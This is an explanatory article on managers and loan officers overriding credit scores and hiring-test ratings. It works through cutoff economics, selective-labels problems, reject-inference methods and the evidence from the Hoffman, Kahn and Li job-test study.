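# Overriding Algorithmic Scores in Hiring and Lending: What Managers and Loan Officers Add or Lose

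## What does it mean to override a score in hiring or lending?

Many employers and lenders give each applicant a score before deciding whether to hire or lend. The score may be a number, a colour or a plain recommendation. It comes from a test or a statistical model that relates the traits of past applicants to how they later performed in the job or repaid the loan. In many firms, a recruiter or manager still makes the final hiring decision, and a loan officer or underwriter (an employee who evaluates loan applications) makes the final lending decision. An override is a decision that differs from what the score recommends, and discretion is the authority to make one.

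The debate over whether people should overrule formulas goes back at least to the American psychologist Paul Meehl. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), he reviewed about twenty studies comparing the forecasts of clinicians and other experts with those of simple statistical rules, and found that the rules did as well or better in nearly all of them. Credit scoring is older than his book. According to *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, the first models appeared more than fifty years before that guidance. Economists began studying job tests much later. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li credit Autor and Scarborough (2008) with the first economics paper to estimate how a job test affected workers' performance.

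### One job application and one loan application

Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service work, similar to data entry, test grading or call-centre work. Applicants first complete an online questionnaire about their computer skills, personality, cognitive skills and how they would handle various situations at work. The company that sells the test has already compared earlier applicants' answers with their later performance to learn which questions predict success. Its algorithm uses the answers to rate each applicant green (high potential), yellow (moderate) or red (lowest). In the study, 48% of applicants were rated green, 32% yellow and 20% red.

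A recruiter then looks at the colour alongside the applicant's résumé and interview. The firms encouraged recruiters to consider the colour but let them hire whom they preferred. In at least one firm, the recruiter only endorsed a candidate, and an operations manager made the final decision. A pool was the group of applicants one recruiter was considering at one location in one month. The average pool had 260 applicants, and about 19% of them were hired.

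When someone applies for a credit card, the bank's file on him typically holds a signed application, proof of identity and evidence of his finances, which may include a credit bureau's report or score. *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2007) lists these documents for bank examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). A companion chapter, the FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024, with text from March 2007), explains how the bank then scores the application. The bank awards points for each answer, such as his income, his time in his job and at his address, and whether he rents or owns. It then adds up the points. If the total is at or above a cutoff, the recommendation is to accept him, and otherwise it is to reject him.

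Instead of a single cutoff score, some banks set a range and have a person review every applicant whose score falls within it. The OCC's *Credit Card Lending*, a handbook for examiners, describes this as the usual arrangement at large retail lenders, where software approves applicants with high scores and rejects those with low ones, and underwriters review the borderline cases. Small banks with few applications tend to treat the score as one input among many, so a person may review every application.

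Unlike the loan, the job has no cutoff, and applicants with any colour rating can be hired. Whether a recruiter went against the test therefore depends on who else was in the pool. Hoffman and colleagues count an exception when a recruiter hires a yellow applicant while a green one in the same pool goes unhired, or hires a red one while a yellow or green one goes unhired. Hiring a yellow applicant from a pool with no greens is not an exception.

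### The forms an override can take

In lending, a low-side override approves an applicant whose score falls below the cutoff, and a high-side override rejects one whose score meets it. In 1997 the OCC recommended measuring each type against the applicants on its own side of the cutoff, so the low-side rate is the share of below-cutoff applicants whom the lender approved. The OCC card handbook includes a sample tracking table. If its entries are counts of applications and the cutoff is 650, the lender approved 72 of 572 applicants below the cutoff (a low-side rate of 12.6%) and rejected 110 of 1,160 at or above it (a high-side rate of 9.5%).

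These rates combine different kinds of decisions. The 1997 guidance sorted overrides by reason. A policy override follows management's special rule for certain applications. An informational override rests on a fact the model lacks, such as a large deposit at the same bank. An intuitive override rests on gut feeling. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew this guidance in April 2026, but the categories are still useful because only some overrides involve anyone's judgement. High-side overrides are the clearest example of ones that typically don't. According to the OCC's *Retail Lending*, they typically happen because the borrower fails another requirement, for instance because of insufficient income or a recent bankruptcy. In those cases, one rule has taken precedence over another, and it would be a mistake to credit or blame the loan officer.

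A bank may send applications that score near the cutoff, say from 190 to 210, to an analyst. Some banks left all of these cases out of their override statistics. The OCC objected and recommended that they count overrides from the top of the band, which is 210 in this example. Otherwise, a bank could reduce its reported overrides by widening the band, without changing any decisions.

An override can also change the terms of a loan without changing whether it is approved. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied companies that sell to other businesses on credit and subscribe to a service that recommends a credit line for each customer. The researchers gave some of these lenders a slider, set to the recommended line, which they could move up or down. A lender who moves a $50,000 line down to $20,000 has overridden the model. A loan officer also makes an override by charging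 a different interest rate from the one the bank set using the score. Bank records may classify this pricing change differently, since the OCC handbook on retail lending lists pricing departures as exceptions to credit policy, separately from score overrides.

### Where a lender puts the cutoff

Suppose a loan earns the lender $800 if the borrower repays and loses it $5,000 if the borrower defaults. If the probability of default is p, the expected profit is

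800 × (1 − p) − 5,000 × p,

which comes to zero when p = 800/5,800, or 13.8%. A borrower with a 10% chance of default is worth $220 on average, and one with a 20% chance costs $360. So a lender that cares only about profit on these loans should put its cutoff at the score where 13.8% of borrowers default.

That 13.8% is the risk of the last borrower the lender approves, not a target for the whole portfolio. If a lender loosens its cutoff until 13.8% of all its loans go bad, losses on the risky borrowers use up the entire profit from the safe ones. This is why the FDIC describes the choice in increments, comparing the revenue a higher approval rate would add with the cost of the extra bad accounts.

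A score mostly just ranks people, so the lender also needs to know the default rate at each score. In an example from the FDIC chapter, a credit bureau's chart shows 1 bad account in 20 at a given score, but the bank finds 5 in 20 among its own customers. With the figures above, a loan at that score would earn $510 on average at the chart's rate but lose $650 at the bank's own rate. The score could rank applicants well in both cases.

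Lenders often set cutoffs somewhere other than the break-even point. The OCC describes three ways to choose a cutoff, based on a target number of new accounts, an acceptable loss rate, or profit. It says that using the number of accounts alone may be the least desirable, because it ignores how the accounts will perform. If a cautious bank sets its cutoff at a 8% default risk when loans at 10% would still be profitable, an officer who approves applicants at 10% will make money for the bank without any information beyond the score. Lowering the required score would have had the same effect.

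A wrong approval accepts someone who turns out badly, and a wrong rejection turns away someone who would have done well. (Researchers often call these "Type I" and "Type II" errors, but they do not all use the same label for the same error.) In the example, a wrong approval costs $5,000 and a wrong rejection costs $800 in lost profit, so the lender needs more than six good loans to make up for each bad one. This makes low-side overrides harder to get right than they look. If 85% of the loans an officer approves this way are repaid, the lender still loses an average of $70 per loan.

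Hiring involves the same two errors as lending, but their costs are harder to measure. In the job-test study, the median stay among workers who had left was 99 days, and one in six left after only a month. The firms paid for training during the first several weeks, so a wrong approval means paying to train someone who soon leaves. After a wrong rejection, the firm loses whatever the better applicant would have added over the person it hired. That loss goes unrecorded because nobody sees how a rejected applicant would have performed, a problem statisticians call selective labels.

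### Why people override

The case for letting people overrule a score rests on what they know. Hard information, such as the income on a payslip or a missed payment in a bureau file, can be recorded as numbers and checked by someone who did not collect it. Soft information comes from contact or context and is hard to record as numbers or verify. Examples are a recruiter's impression from an interview and a loan officer's sense of how a shop owner deals with her suppliers. In the hiring study, the firm could check a test score directly but had to take the recruiter's word for the interview.

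Costello and colleagues point out that machines can process soft information if it is publicly available. A model cannot use information that only the loan officer has. It can also lack hard information, such as the large deposit mentioned above. If officers keep approving applicants because of their deposits, the bank can add deposits to the model, and those overrides become unnecessary. The OCC treats overrides partly as a sign that the model may leave out something important.

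Meehl gave a well-known example of knowledge that should override a score. An equation gives a high probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would disregard the equation. But people also see such exceptions where there are none. An interviewer may be overconfident about reading candidates, or may just like people who resemble him. Hoffman and colleagues cite a case study of elite professional firms in which shared leisure activities were among the most important determinants of who got hired. And a loan officer whose bonus depends on how many loans he makes has a reason to find merit in a weak application. Economists call this an agency problem, meaning that the person deciding has different interests from the firm.

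A firm benefits from an override when the person knows something the score doesn't capture, but it would do better to follow the score when the person is mistaken, biased or has a financial reason to want another result. Head office can't tell which kind of manager it has by counting overrides, because well-informed and badly biased managers will both overrule a hiring test often, as Hoffman and colleagues show in a formal model. The later performance of the people these managers hired may help distinguish them.

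Some overrides fit neither description. Costello and colleagues note that a lender may extend more credit because rivals are courting the same customer. That can be a sensible business decision even if the customer is more likely to pay late. The model predicts credit risk, but the lender also wants sales, so a lender can have good reason to override an accurate prediction.

### Three comparisons that people confuse

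Arguments about overrides tend to draw on research on different questions. In Meehl's studies, a person and a model made separate predictions about the same cases, and the researcher checked which were more accurate. This comparison is useful to a firm considering replacing one with the other. It is much less informative about overrides, because an expert working alone has no score to overrule.

A more direct way to judge overrides is to compare a person using a model with the model alone. In lending, this means comparing the decisions a loan officer made after seeing the scores with those the bank would have made by always following the scores. The result can differ from that of Meehl's contest. A loan officer might predict worse than the model across a thousand ordinary applications and still improve on it if she overrides it only in the occasional broken-leg case.

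Field studies often make a different comparison, between more discretion and less. Costello and colleagues gave the slider to a randomly chosen half of 428 lenders. They say explicitly that they were not testing humans against machines. The lenders without the slider saw the same scores and could still lend more or less than the recommended line. After the slider was introduced, the gap between actual and recommended lending grew by 18% more among lenders who had it than among those who did not. They sometimes call their benchmark the model alone, but "people with less room to depart from the model" would be a fairer description.

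The job-test study, which was not an experiment, also compares more use of discretion with less. Every recruiter could overrule the test, and Hoffman and colleagues compared those who appeared to do so often with those who did so rarely. Their paper separately compares workers hired before and after the firms introduced the test. This second comparison measures the gain from giving recruiters a score, which could be large whether or not they were wise to overrule it.

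The effect of giving people more or less discretion also depends on how much they had to begin with. An officer who is allowed five overrides a month will presumably use them on her clearest cases. If the bank then allows her fifty, she may have much weaker reasons for the other forty-five, so a gain from the first five is poor evidence that the rest will help.

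## How can an override be judged when rejected applicants leave no record?

Suppose a bank's model predicts that 12% of the 1,000 applicants below its cutoff would default. A loan officer approves 100 of them anyway, and 6 default, which is half the predicted rate. She may have picked the safer applicants. If the model was right about the group as a whole, 120 of the 1,000 would have defaulted, including 114 of the 900 she turned down, or 12.7%. Or the model may have overestimated the risk for everyone below the cutoff. In that case, 6% of all 1,000 would have defaulted, and approving 100 at random would have produced about the same result.

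The 100 loans can't show whether the officer was skilled or the model was bad, because either would lead to six defaults. Luck is a third possibility, since 100 applicants drawn at random from a group with a 12% default rate would produce six or fewer defaults about 4% of the time. A larger sample would rule out luck, but the bank still couldn't tell which of the other two explanations was right.

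The bank should respond differently in each case. In the earlier figures, a repaid loan earns $800 and a default costs $5,000. If the officer chose well, approving the other 900 would earn the bank only about $65 per loan. If the model was wrong, approving them would earn $452 per loan, and the bank should fix the model or lower the cutoff instead of relying on the officer.

This is called the selective labels problem, after *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017). The paper used the example of bail, where nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have come back to court. Several of the methods below were also developed for bail decisions. Lending adds another condition, because a lender sees whether an applicant defaults only if it approves him and he then accepts the terms (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022, *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms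 under Unobserved Confounding*). If the safest applicants take a better offer elsewhere, the remaining loans will make an officer's decisions look worse than they were.

### What low-side and high-side overrides leave behind

A low-side override produces a loan, so the bank can work out whether it made money. The officer's 94 good loans earned $75,200 and her 6 bad ones lost $30,000, for a profit of $45,200. The bank would have made nothing on these applicants if it had followed the score, so it can tell that her overrides made money without knowing anything about the other 900. But it can't tell whether her judgement contributed to the profit.

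When a loan officer makes a high-side override, rejecting an applicant who passed the cutoff, there is no loan outcome to judge it by. Suppose she rejects 100 such applicants. If 5% of them would have defaulted, she cost the bank $51,000 in lost profit. If she noticed something worrying and 25% would have defaulted, she saved it $65,000. The bank's records look the same either way. If the bank reviews overrides by how the loans turned out, it will catch her wrong approvals but never her wrong rejections, which gives her a reason to reject when in doubt.

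Overrides are harder to judge in hiring than in lending, because even a low-side override lacks a simple comparison. If a recruiter hires a red-rated applicant over a green-rated one, the firm sees how the red-rated worker performs. But it would otherwise have filled the job with the green-rated applicant, whose work it never saw. The job-test study partly addresses this by looking at passed-over applicants whom the firm hired later.

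### Models that learn from past approvals

Missing outcomes distort the score as well as the assessment of the officer. Suppose she chose well, perhaps because she visited each applicant's shop, and the bank then trains its next model on her loans. In that data, only 6% of low-scoring applicants default. Because the data doesn't include what she learned on her visits, the new model recommends approving similar applicants, including those she would have turned away, and they default at 12.7%.

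If officers have always rejected a certain kind of applicant, the data contain no evidence that they were wrong. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, a study of résumé screening, Cowgill (2020) argues that inconsistent screeners help fill this gap because they let through some people they would normally reject, and a model can learn from how those people do. In his theory, an algorithm can remove human bias from its training data only if the human decisions were noisy enough. Otherwise it will repeat the bias or make it worse.

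Testing a model on approved applicants makes it look better than it is. Crook and Banasik (2002), in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, measured by how much, using rare data from a credit provider that had accepted virtually everyone who applied in part of 1997. They could treat some of these applicants as rejected and still see how their accounts turned out. In one test they built a model using only the best-scoring fifth of applicants. It classified 89.3% of similar applicants correctly, but only 70.2% of all applicants. Since 89% of the top fifth were good accounts, a model that classified everyone as good would have done almost as well on that group.

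*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites later research that found the same for credit algorithms. It adds that tests on approved applicants misstate a model's fairness as well as its accuracy.

*AI-BAAM* (2025), which builds a credit score for small Malaysian businesses from their bank statements, acknowledges that training a model on approved applicants biases it. It then scores the rejected applicants with that same model, finds none in the low-risk category, and concludes that the rejections were not arbitrary. This reasoning is circular, because the scores show only that the model's results match the lenders' decisions, which would also happen if both were wrong about a type of business.

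### Reject inference

Lenders have long tried to fill the gap by estimating how rejected applicants would have repaid, which they call reject inference. Hand and Henley (1993), in *Can reject inference ever work?*, concluded that knowing the rejected applicants' characteristics does not help without further assumptions. For example, a bank that knows the income and address of all 900 people its officer turned down still has to assume something about how rejected applicants with those characteristics would have repaid.

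Reweighting, also called augmentation, rests on the simplest assumption, that approved and rejected applicants with similar chances of approval would repay equally often. The analyst estimates each applicant's chance of approval under the old system, sorts applicants into bands by that chance, and uses the approved applicants in each band to represent the rejected ones. If the officer's 1,000 applicants form one band, each of her 100 loans counts ten times, so 6 defaults become 60 and the estimated default rate is 6%. That estimate depends on the assumption about rejected applicants, so it isn't evidence that the model was wrong.

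According to Crook and Banasik, Hand and Henley's criticism is that this assumption fails when the new model omits something that influenced the old decisions and also predicts default. What an officer learns on a visit is exactly this kind of information. Overrides also cause a problem earlier in the procedure, because an analyst can reproduce the old approval rule perfectly only if nobody departed from it.

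In extrapolation, the analyst fits a model to the approved loans, uses it to label each rejected applicant as good or bad, and then fits a new model to everyone. If approved and rejected applicants follow the same pattern, the new model will be nearly identical to the old one, but it will look more precise because the predicted labels count as data. If they don't, many of the labels will be wrong.

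Parcelling allows for rejected applicants being worse risks than approved applicants with similar scores. The analyst sorts the rejected applicants into score bands and labels a share of each band as defaults, usually a larger share than among the approved applicants in that band. If he assumes that rejected applicants default at twice the approved rate, he labels 108 of the 900 as defaults, and the default rate for all 1,000 is 11.4%. A multiple of 2.1 gives the model's original 12%. He can't determine the right multiple from the bank's data, so parcelling can support either explanation of the officer's record.

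Crook and Banasik tested reweighting on their sample of 9,668 English and Welsh applicants. They divided the applicants into fifths by score and pretended that the lender had accepted only the top fifth, then the top two fifths, and so on. The table gives the chance that each model ranks a random good account above a random bad one when tested on all applicants. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

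| Share accepted | Model of accepted applicants, unadjusted | Same, with reweighting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 20% | 0.782 | 0.737 |
| Top 40% | 0.793 | 0.710 |
| Top 60% | 0.801 | 0.792 |
| Top 80% | 0.804 | 0.804 |
| Everyone | 0.805 | 0.805 |

Reweighting made the ranking clearly worse when the lender accepted only the top 20% or 40% of applicants, where a correction had the most potential to help. It made little difference at higher acceptance rates. Extrapolation barely changed anything, and Crook and Banasik call it "both useless and harmless". Neither method could have improved the ranking much, because a model built on the top fifth alone ranked applicants almost as well as one built on everybody. Choosing the cutoff was the larger problem. When the researchers set it using the true share of good accounts among all applicants, the top-fifth model's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 72.6%,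 compared with 73.5% with full data.

These results may overstate how well reject inference works in banks where officers often override scores. Nobody had used private information to choose the accepted applicants in the sample. Crook and Banasik imitated overrides by leaving some of the variables used in the accept-reject rule out of the repayment model, which is a mild substitute for the private information of an officer who has met the borrower. A follow-up on the same sample, *Reject Inference Augmentation and Sample Selection*, tested a bivariate probit, which models approval and default together and allows unrecorded factors to affect both. It reports that this method achieved only a small part of the modest improvement available.

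Recent work hasn't solved the problem. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) revisits a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 consumer credit applications and had 169 defaults. A 2013 analysis statistically corrected for the rejected applicants, but one of the people who wrote it now argues that the bank's data cannot determine what the method was meant to correct. The 2026 paper also cites Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), who found that when lenders retrain a model repeatedly, reject inference can raise its accuracy while its recall (the share of target cases it identifies) collapses.

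Even the recorded data on rejected applicants and borrowers may not be comparable. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 data from the online lender LendingClub, covering 53,367 loans and 337,277 rejected applications. The loan amount listed for rejected applicants is what they asked for, but for borrowers it may be a smaller amount set by the credit department. An analyst who matches the two groups on loan amount may therefore compare people who asked for different sums, which matters if smaller loans are easier to repay.

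Some methods use evidence from outside the lender's own loans. If a rejected applicant borrowed elsewhere, his credit bureau file may show whether he repaid. Crook and Banasik describe a test on business leases by Ash and Meester, in which bureau data brought the predicted share of bad accounts considerably closer to the actual share. *An Empirical Survey of Reject Inference Techniques* (Gregory and Etimova, 2013) describes a simpler version for the credit bureau Experian. It looks up a general credit score at the end of the loan period and assumes that approved and declined applicants with the same later score performed alike. But the rejected applicants who found credit elsewhere had been accepted by another lender, so they are a selected group too. They may also have borrowed on different terms.

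De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose that when almost every officer would reject an applicant, the analyst should use that consensus as a label in place of the missing outcome. In simulations, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) found that a method of this kind performed best in every case except the one where it is expected to fail. If all the officers share a mistake, the model would be trained to treat it as correct, so the method is a poor way to find out whether the officers were right.

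### Comparing lenient and strict officers

Some officers approve more applicants than others. If applications reach them at random, a bank can estimate how the extra loans perform by comparing the officers' defaults. Suppose two officers each receive 1,000 random applications. The strict one approves 600, of whom 54 default, and the lenient one approves 800, of whom 88 default. The lenient officer made 200 more loans and had 34 more defaults, so the extra loans defaulted at a rate of 17%. The break-even rate is 13.8%, so her leniency cost the bank $37,200.

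Economists call the assignment to an officer an instrumental variable, which is something that changes who gets a loan but has no other connection with who repays. The method fails if a branch sends its difficult cases to a senior officer, because the two groups of applicants then differ from the start. It also fails if the lenient officer phones borrowers who fall behind, since some of them will repay because of her calls. A bank is in a good position to make this comparison if it gives each application to the next free officer, but not if its officers look after their own customers.

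The 17% figure also requires that the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one would. Suppose instead that the strict officer approved 50 people whom the lenient officer would have rejected, and 3 of them defaulted. The lenient officer must then have approved 250 people whom the strict officer would have rejected, and 37 of them defaulted, a rate of 14.8% rather than 17%.

Even when the assumptions hold, the result covers only applicants on whom the officers disagree. It doesn't show how the 200 people whom even the lenient officer rejected would have done. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* defends such estimates on the grounds that its question was about defendants at the margin of release. The same defence often applies to overrides, because a bank deciding whether to allow its officers fifty overrides a month instead of five needs to know about the additional applicants they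 would approve, not the average applicant.

Lakkaraju and colleagues use a method called contraction, which relies on differences in leniency to compare a person with a model. In the example, the analyst takes the lenient officer's 800 loans and has the model drop the 200 it rates as riskiest. That leaves 600, the same number as the strict officer approved, and the bank knows how all of them turned out. If 42 defaulted, the model did better than the strict officer, who had 54 defaults. However, the model's 600 come only from applicants the lenient officer had already approved. If she rejected the other 200 using something she learned in person, the model's result partly reflects her judgment.

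### Putting bounds on what the rejected applicants would have done

An analyst who can't justify a single estimate of the default rate can still give a range. If he assumes nothing about the 900 rejected applicants, any number of them could have defaulted, so the rate for all 1,000 is between 0.6% and 90.6%, a range too wide to be much use.

Rambachan and colleagues narrow the range of possible default rates by limiting how much approved and rejected applicants with the same recorded traits can differ. Suppose the bank assumes that the people its officer rejected would default at between 1 and 2.5 times the 6% rate of those she approved. The rate for rejected applicants is then between 6% and 15%, and the rate for the whole group is between 6% and 14.1%. The analyst still chooses the multiple, as in parcelling, but readers can see how the answer depends on it.

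They applied this to personal loans at a large Australian bank. When they ignored everything missing from the records, a benchmark credit score appeared more accurate for higher-income applicants than for lower-income ones. They then calculated how different the approved and unapproved applicants would have to be for this gap to disappear, so that people who know the bank can judge whether a difference that large is plausible. Their framework can also use a substitute outcome, such as default on a credit card by someone who was refused a mortgage, provided that card default predicts mortgage default as well among rejected applicants as among approved ones.

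Random assignment can provide bounds without anyone choosing a multiple. The lenient officer made 800 loans, of which 88 defaulted, and between 0 and 200 of the 200 applicants she rejected would also have defaulted. If all 1,000 of her applicants had received loans, then, between 88 and 288 would have defaulted. The strict officer's 1,000 applicants came from the same population, so the same range applies to them, apart from chance. Since 54 of her borrowers defaulted, between 34 and 234 of the 400 people she rejected would have done so, or between 8.5% and 58.5%. These bounds don't depend on assuming that the lenient officer would have approved everyone the strict one did.

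Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, uses bounds like these to test whether a decision-maker makes mistakes. Suppose a loan officer approves some applicants with new jobs, and 25% of them default. She also rejects some applicants with long-held jobs, and the bounds show that at most 20% of those would have defaulted. If she approves people only when their risk is below some limit, that limit must be at least 25% to explain the approvals and at most 20% to explain the rejections. No limit satisfies both, so nothing she learned in person can justify her decisions.

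The test depends on deciding which traits may legitimately change the limit. A bank may accept more risk on a larger loan because it earns more interest, so the analyst should compare only loans of similar size. Rambachan proves that the test can never find a mistake if every recorded trait might affect the decision-maker's payoff, or if the rejected applicants' outcomes could take any value. Passing the test shows only that some combination of private information and preferences could explain an officer's decisions, not that her judgement was good. Still, the test has detected errors in practice. Rambachan found that at least 20% of New York judges setting bail made systematic errors.

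*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible answers when the decision-maker had information that is missing from the data. For a single answer, it requires that approved and rejected people with the same recorded traits would have had the same outcomes on average, and that every type of applicant had some chance of approval. The first condition fails when an officer has useful soft information, and the second fails when a cutoff is strictly enforced.

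### Accepting some rejected applicants at random

The most direct remedy is for the bank to lend to some of the people it would normally reject, chosen by lottery. It might approve 200 of the officer's 900 rejected applicants. About 25 should default if she chose well, and about 12 if the model was wrong. Despite chance variation, 200 loans would usually be enough to tell the two cases apart. A sample of 50 would usually be too small, because the expected numbers of defaults would be only about 6 and 3.

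To check high-side overrides, the bank would have to overrule the officer, for example by approving a random tenth of the applicants above the cutoff whom she wanted to reject. This would produce repayment records that would not exist if she rejected them all. Random approval would also supply the number that mattered most in Crook and Banasik's tests, the share of good accounts among all applicants.

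Few lenders are willing to pay for such a lottery. If 25% of the 200 loans to rejected applicants defaulted, the bank would lose about $130,000, and 50 borrowers would have a default on their records. A cautious bank may leave the riskiest applicants out of the lottery, but then it learns nothing about them. The bank should keep the officer from knowing which loans came from the lottery, because she might watch those borrowers more closely or give them less help. If the loans run for several years, the economy may have changed by the time the results are in.

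### When the person has a different goal

All of these methods compare decisions by the outcome a study measures, but a loan officer may care about something else. Suppose she approves borrowers who score below the cutoff, and 16% of them default, so the bank loses an average of $128 per loan. If each borrower also brings in a business account worth $200 to the bank, the bank gains an average of $72 per borrower. Her judgement would still look poor in a study that counts only defaults.

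An override can look like a mistake because the measured outcome leaves out something the decision-maker values. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), which compares judges with an algorithm, calls this omitted payoffs bias. It can affect hiring studies too. If researchers measure how long workers stay, a recruiter who favours people who are good at training their colleagues will appear to make mistakes whenever those people leave early. Accepting applicants at random doesn't solve this problem, because it gives researchers more data on the same incomplete outcome.

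Measuring profit instead of default would fix the loan example if the bank credited the new deposits to the loan. But not every payoff that the default rate leaves out should count in the officer's favour. For example, she may approve weak applicants to earn a commission on each loan, a goal the bank doesn't share.

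## Did managers who overruled a job test hire better workers?

Managers who overruled the test hired worse workers on average, judging by how long people stayed in the job. Hoffman and colleagues found that managers who went against the test's green, yellow and red ratings more often than others at the same location hired people who left sooner. The researchers concluded that managers couldn't have overruled the test only because they knew better, and that bias or mistakes must often be involved.

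The 15 firms' records cover 265,648 hires at 127 locations. For the 91,319 people hired after testing began, the records also list which of 445 recruiters handled the application. They include the ratings of 403,006 applicants from that period, most of whom the firms did not hire. The test usually took 30 to 60 minutes and included samples of the work. Recruiters saw the colour rating and sometimes a typing score, but not the underlying results on personality or cognitive skill.

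Length of stay was an obvious measure of a good hire at these firms, since many people left soon after their paid training. The test's seller promoted it as a way to reduce turnover. Among workers who had left, greens had stayed 122 days on average, yellows 110 and reds 92. The gaps might have been wider if the firms had hired applicants at random, because recruiters presumably took only the more promising yellows and reds. Recruiters paid some attention to the ratings, since in the average pool they hired 23% of greens, 18% of yellows and 8% of reds.

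### Why good and bad recruiters both make exceptions

Hoffman and colleagues use a formal model to work out when the later performance of a recruiter's hires can help tell good judgement from bias. The model has only two colours, green and yellow, and the recruiter's payoff from hiring someone is

U = (1 − k)a + kb.

Here a is the worker's value to the firm, and b is anything else that draws the recruiter to an applicant, such as a shared hobby or a mistaken belief about what makes a good worker. The model assumes that b has nothing to do with a or with the colour. The weight k is 0 for a recruiter who wants only what the firm wants, and 1 for one who ignores the firm's interests completely. The recruiter knows b but can't observe a. She sees the applicant's colour and forms an impression from the interview and résumé,

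s = a + error.

The larger her typical error, the less information she has.

A sensible recruiter starts from the average for the applicant's test colour and moves part of the way towards her own impression, going further the more reliable her impressions are. Suppose yellows stay 100 days on average and greens 120, and an interview suggests that a certain yellow applicant would stay 180. If her impressions deserve a weight of one sixteenth, she forecasts 105 days and still prefers an average green. If they deserve a weight of one quarter, she forecasts 120 days and rates the two equally. A recruiter with better information therefore makes more exceptions, because she more often expects a yellow applicant to stay longer than a green one.

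Bias also leads to more exceptions. As the manager gives more weight to b, the 20-day difference between the colours matters less to her, and she hires more yellows ahead of greens. Her hires get worse because b is unrelated to how long people stay.

The table applies the paper's formulas to invented figures. Half the applicants are green, the recruiter hires a fifth of all applicants, and stays within each colour have a standard deviation of 80 days. The two unbiased recruiters weight their impressions as above. The biased recruiter has the less reliable impressions and sets k at 0.5, and b has a standard deviation equivalent to 35 days. The last column shows the average stay if the firm let each recruiter choose only among greens.

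| Recruiter | Yellows as a share of hires | Average stay, free choice | Average stay, greens only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unbiased, weaker information | 18% | 141 days | 139 days |
| Unbiased, better information | 33% | 168 days | 159 days |
| Biased, weaker information | 33% | 127 days | 130 days |

The better-informed recruiter and the biased one make equally many exceptions, but the better-informed recruiter's hires stay 168 days and the biased recruiter's stay 127. If the recruiters who make the most exceptions have the worst hires, better information can't fully explain their exceptions. The paper's proof that better information improves hires covers only unbiased recruiters, so this result would show only that recruiters who make many exceptions have some bias, not how much.

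A firm could still be better off with the biased recruiter than with the test alone. Her hires would stay an average of 130 days if she chose only green applicants, and her exceptions reduce that by about three days. If the firm picked green applicants at random, its hires would stay only 120 days. She does better than that because her interviews help her choose among applicants of the same colour.

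### How to count exceptions

Two recruiters with the same judgement can make different numbers of exceptions because they face different applicants. Someone whose pool contains only greens can't make any. Hoffman and colleagues therefore measure exceptions as a share of the most that the pool allowed:

exception rate = (yellow hires × unhired greens + red hires × unhired greens and yellows) ÷ maximum possible.

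The numerator counts pairs of people in which the recruiter hired only the lower-rated one. Suppose a pool has 50 greens, 30 yellows and 20 reds, and the recruiter hires 14 greens, 4 yellows and 1 red. That leaves 36 greens and 26 yellows unhired. The recruiter chose each of the 4 yellows over 36 greens, which makes 144 pairs, and chose the red over all 62 unhired greens and yellows, for a total of 206 pairs.

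The researchers calculate the maximum by assuming the recruiter fills the jobs with reds first, then yellows. This pool has enough reds for all 19 jobs, and each red would be hired ahead of 80 greens and yellows, making 1,520 pairs. The exception rate is therefore 206/1,520, or 14%. Drawing 19 names from this pool at random would give an average rate of about 32%.

The actual exception rate averaged 22% across pools. In pools that accounted for 86% of hires, recruiters made fewer exceptions than random hiring would have produced, so they generally followed the test to some extent. Recruiters' average rates, weighted toward pools with more hires, had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, so some recruiters overruled the test much more than others.

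Dividing by the maximum can give very different choices the same rate in small cases. A recruiter who makes a single hire and takes the only yellow over 100 greens gets a rate of 100%, because he has made every exception available to him. A recruiter who takes a yellow over a single green also gets 100%, although passing over 100 greens looks much more like a rejection of the test.

### What happened to length of stay

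Before looking at exceptions, Hoffman and colleagues checked whether the test improved hiring. The firms introduced it at different locations at different times, so the researchers could compare changes at locations that had just adopted it with changes at those that had not. With all controls included, they found that testing lengthened job stays by 0.23 log points, or about 26%. The share of hires who lasted a year rose by 7.5 percentage points. These estimates come from firms that chose to buy the test, and others might gain less.

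The researchers adjusted for hiring dates and for the 21% of workers who were still employed when the data ended, because workers hired earlier had more time to build up long stays. Without these adjustments, testing appears to shorten stays. Among workers who had left by the end of the data, those hired before testing had stayed an average of 252 days, compared with 116 days for those hired afterwards.

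They also looked for signs that firms had introduced the test where turnover was about to improve anyway. The date a location adopted the test had no clear relationship with its earlier turnover, the trend in that turnover, or local unemployment. The estimated gain was larger at firms that probably had no job test before this one, as one would expect if the test caused it.

The main analysis of exceptions compares recruiters at the same location after testing began. Those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time. This estimate controls for the number of applicants, the share hired, the mix of colours, the hiring date and the type of position. It is only just statistically significant, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 10%.

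A second comparison uses the data from before testing. At a location with an average exception rate, the test lengthened stays by 0.23 log points, but each additional standard deviation in the exception rate reduced that gain by 0.14. Stays therefore lengthened by about 46% at locations one standard deviation below the average exception rate and by about 10% at those one standard deviation above it. One sentence in the working paper reverses this result, placing the larger gains at locations with the most exceptions, but the paper's regression results and graphs show that those locations gained least.

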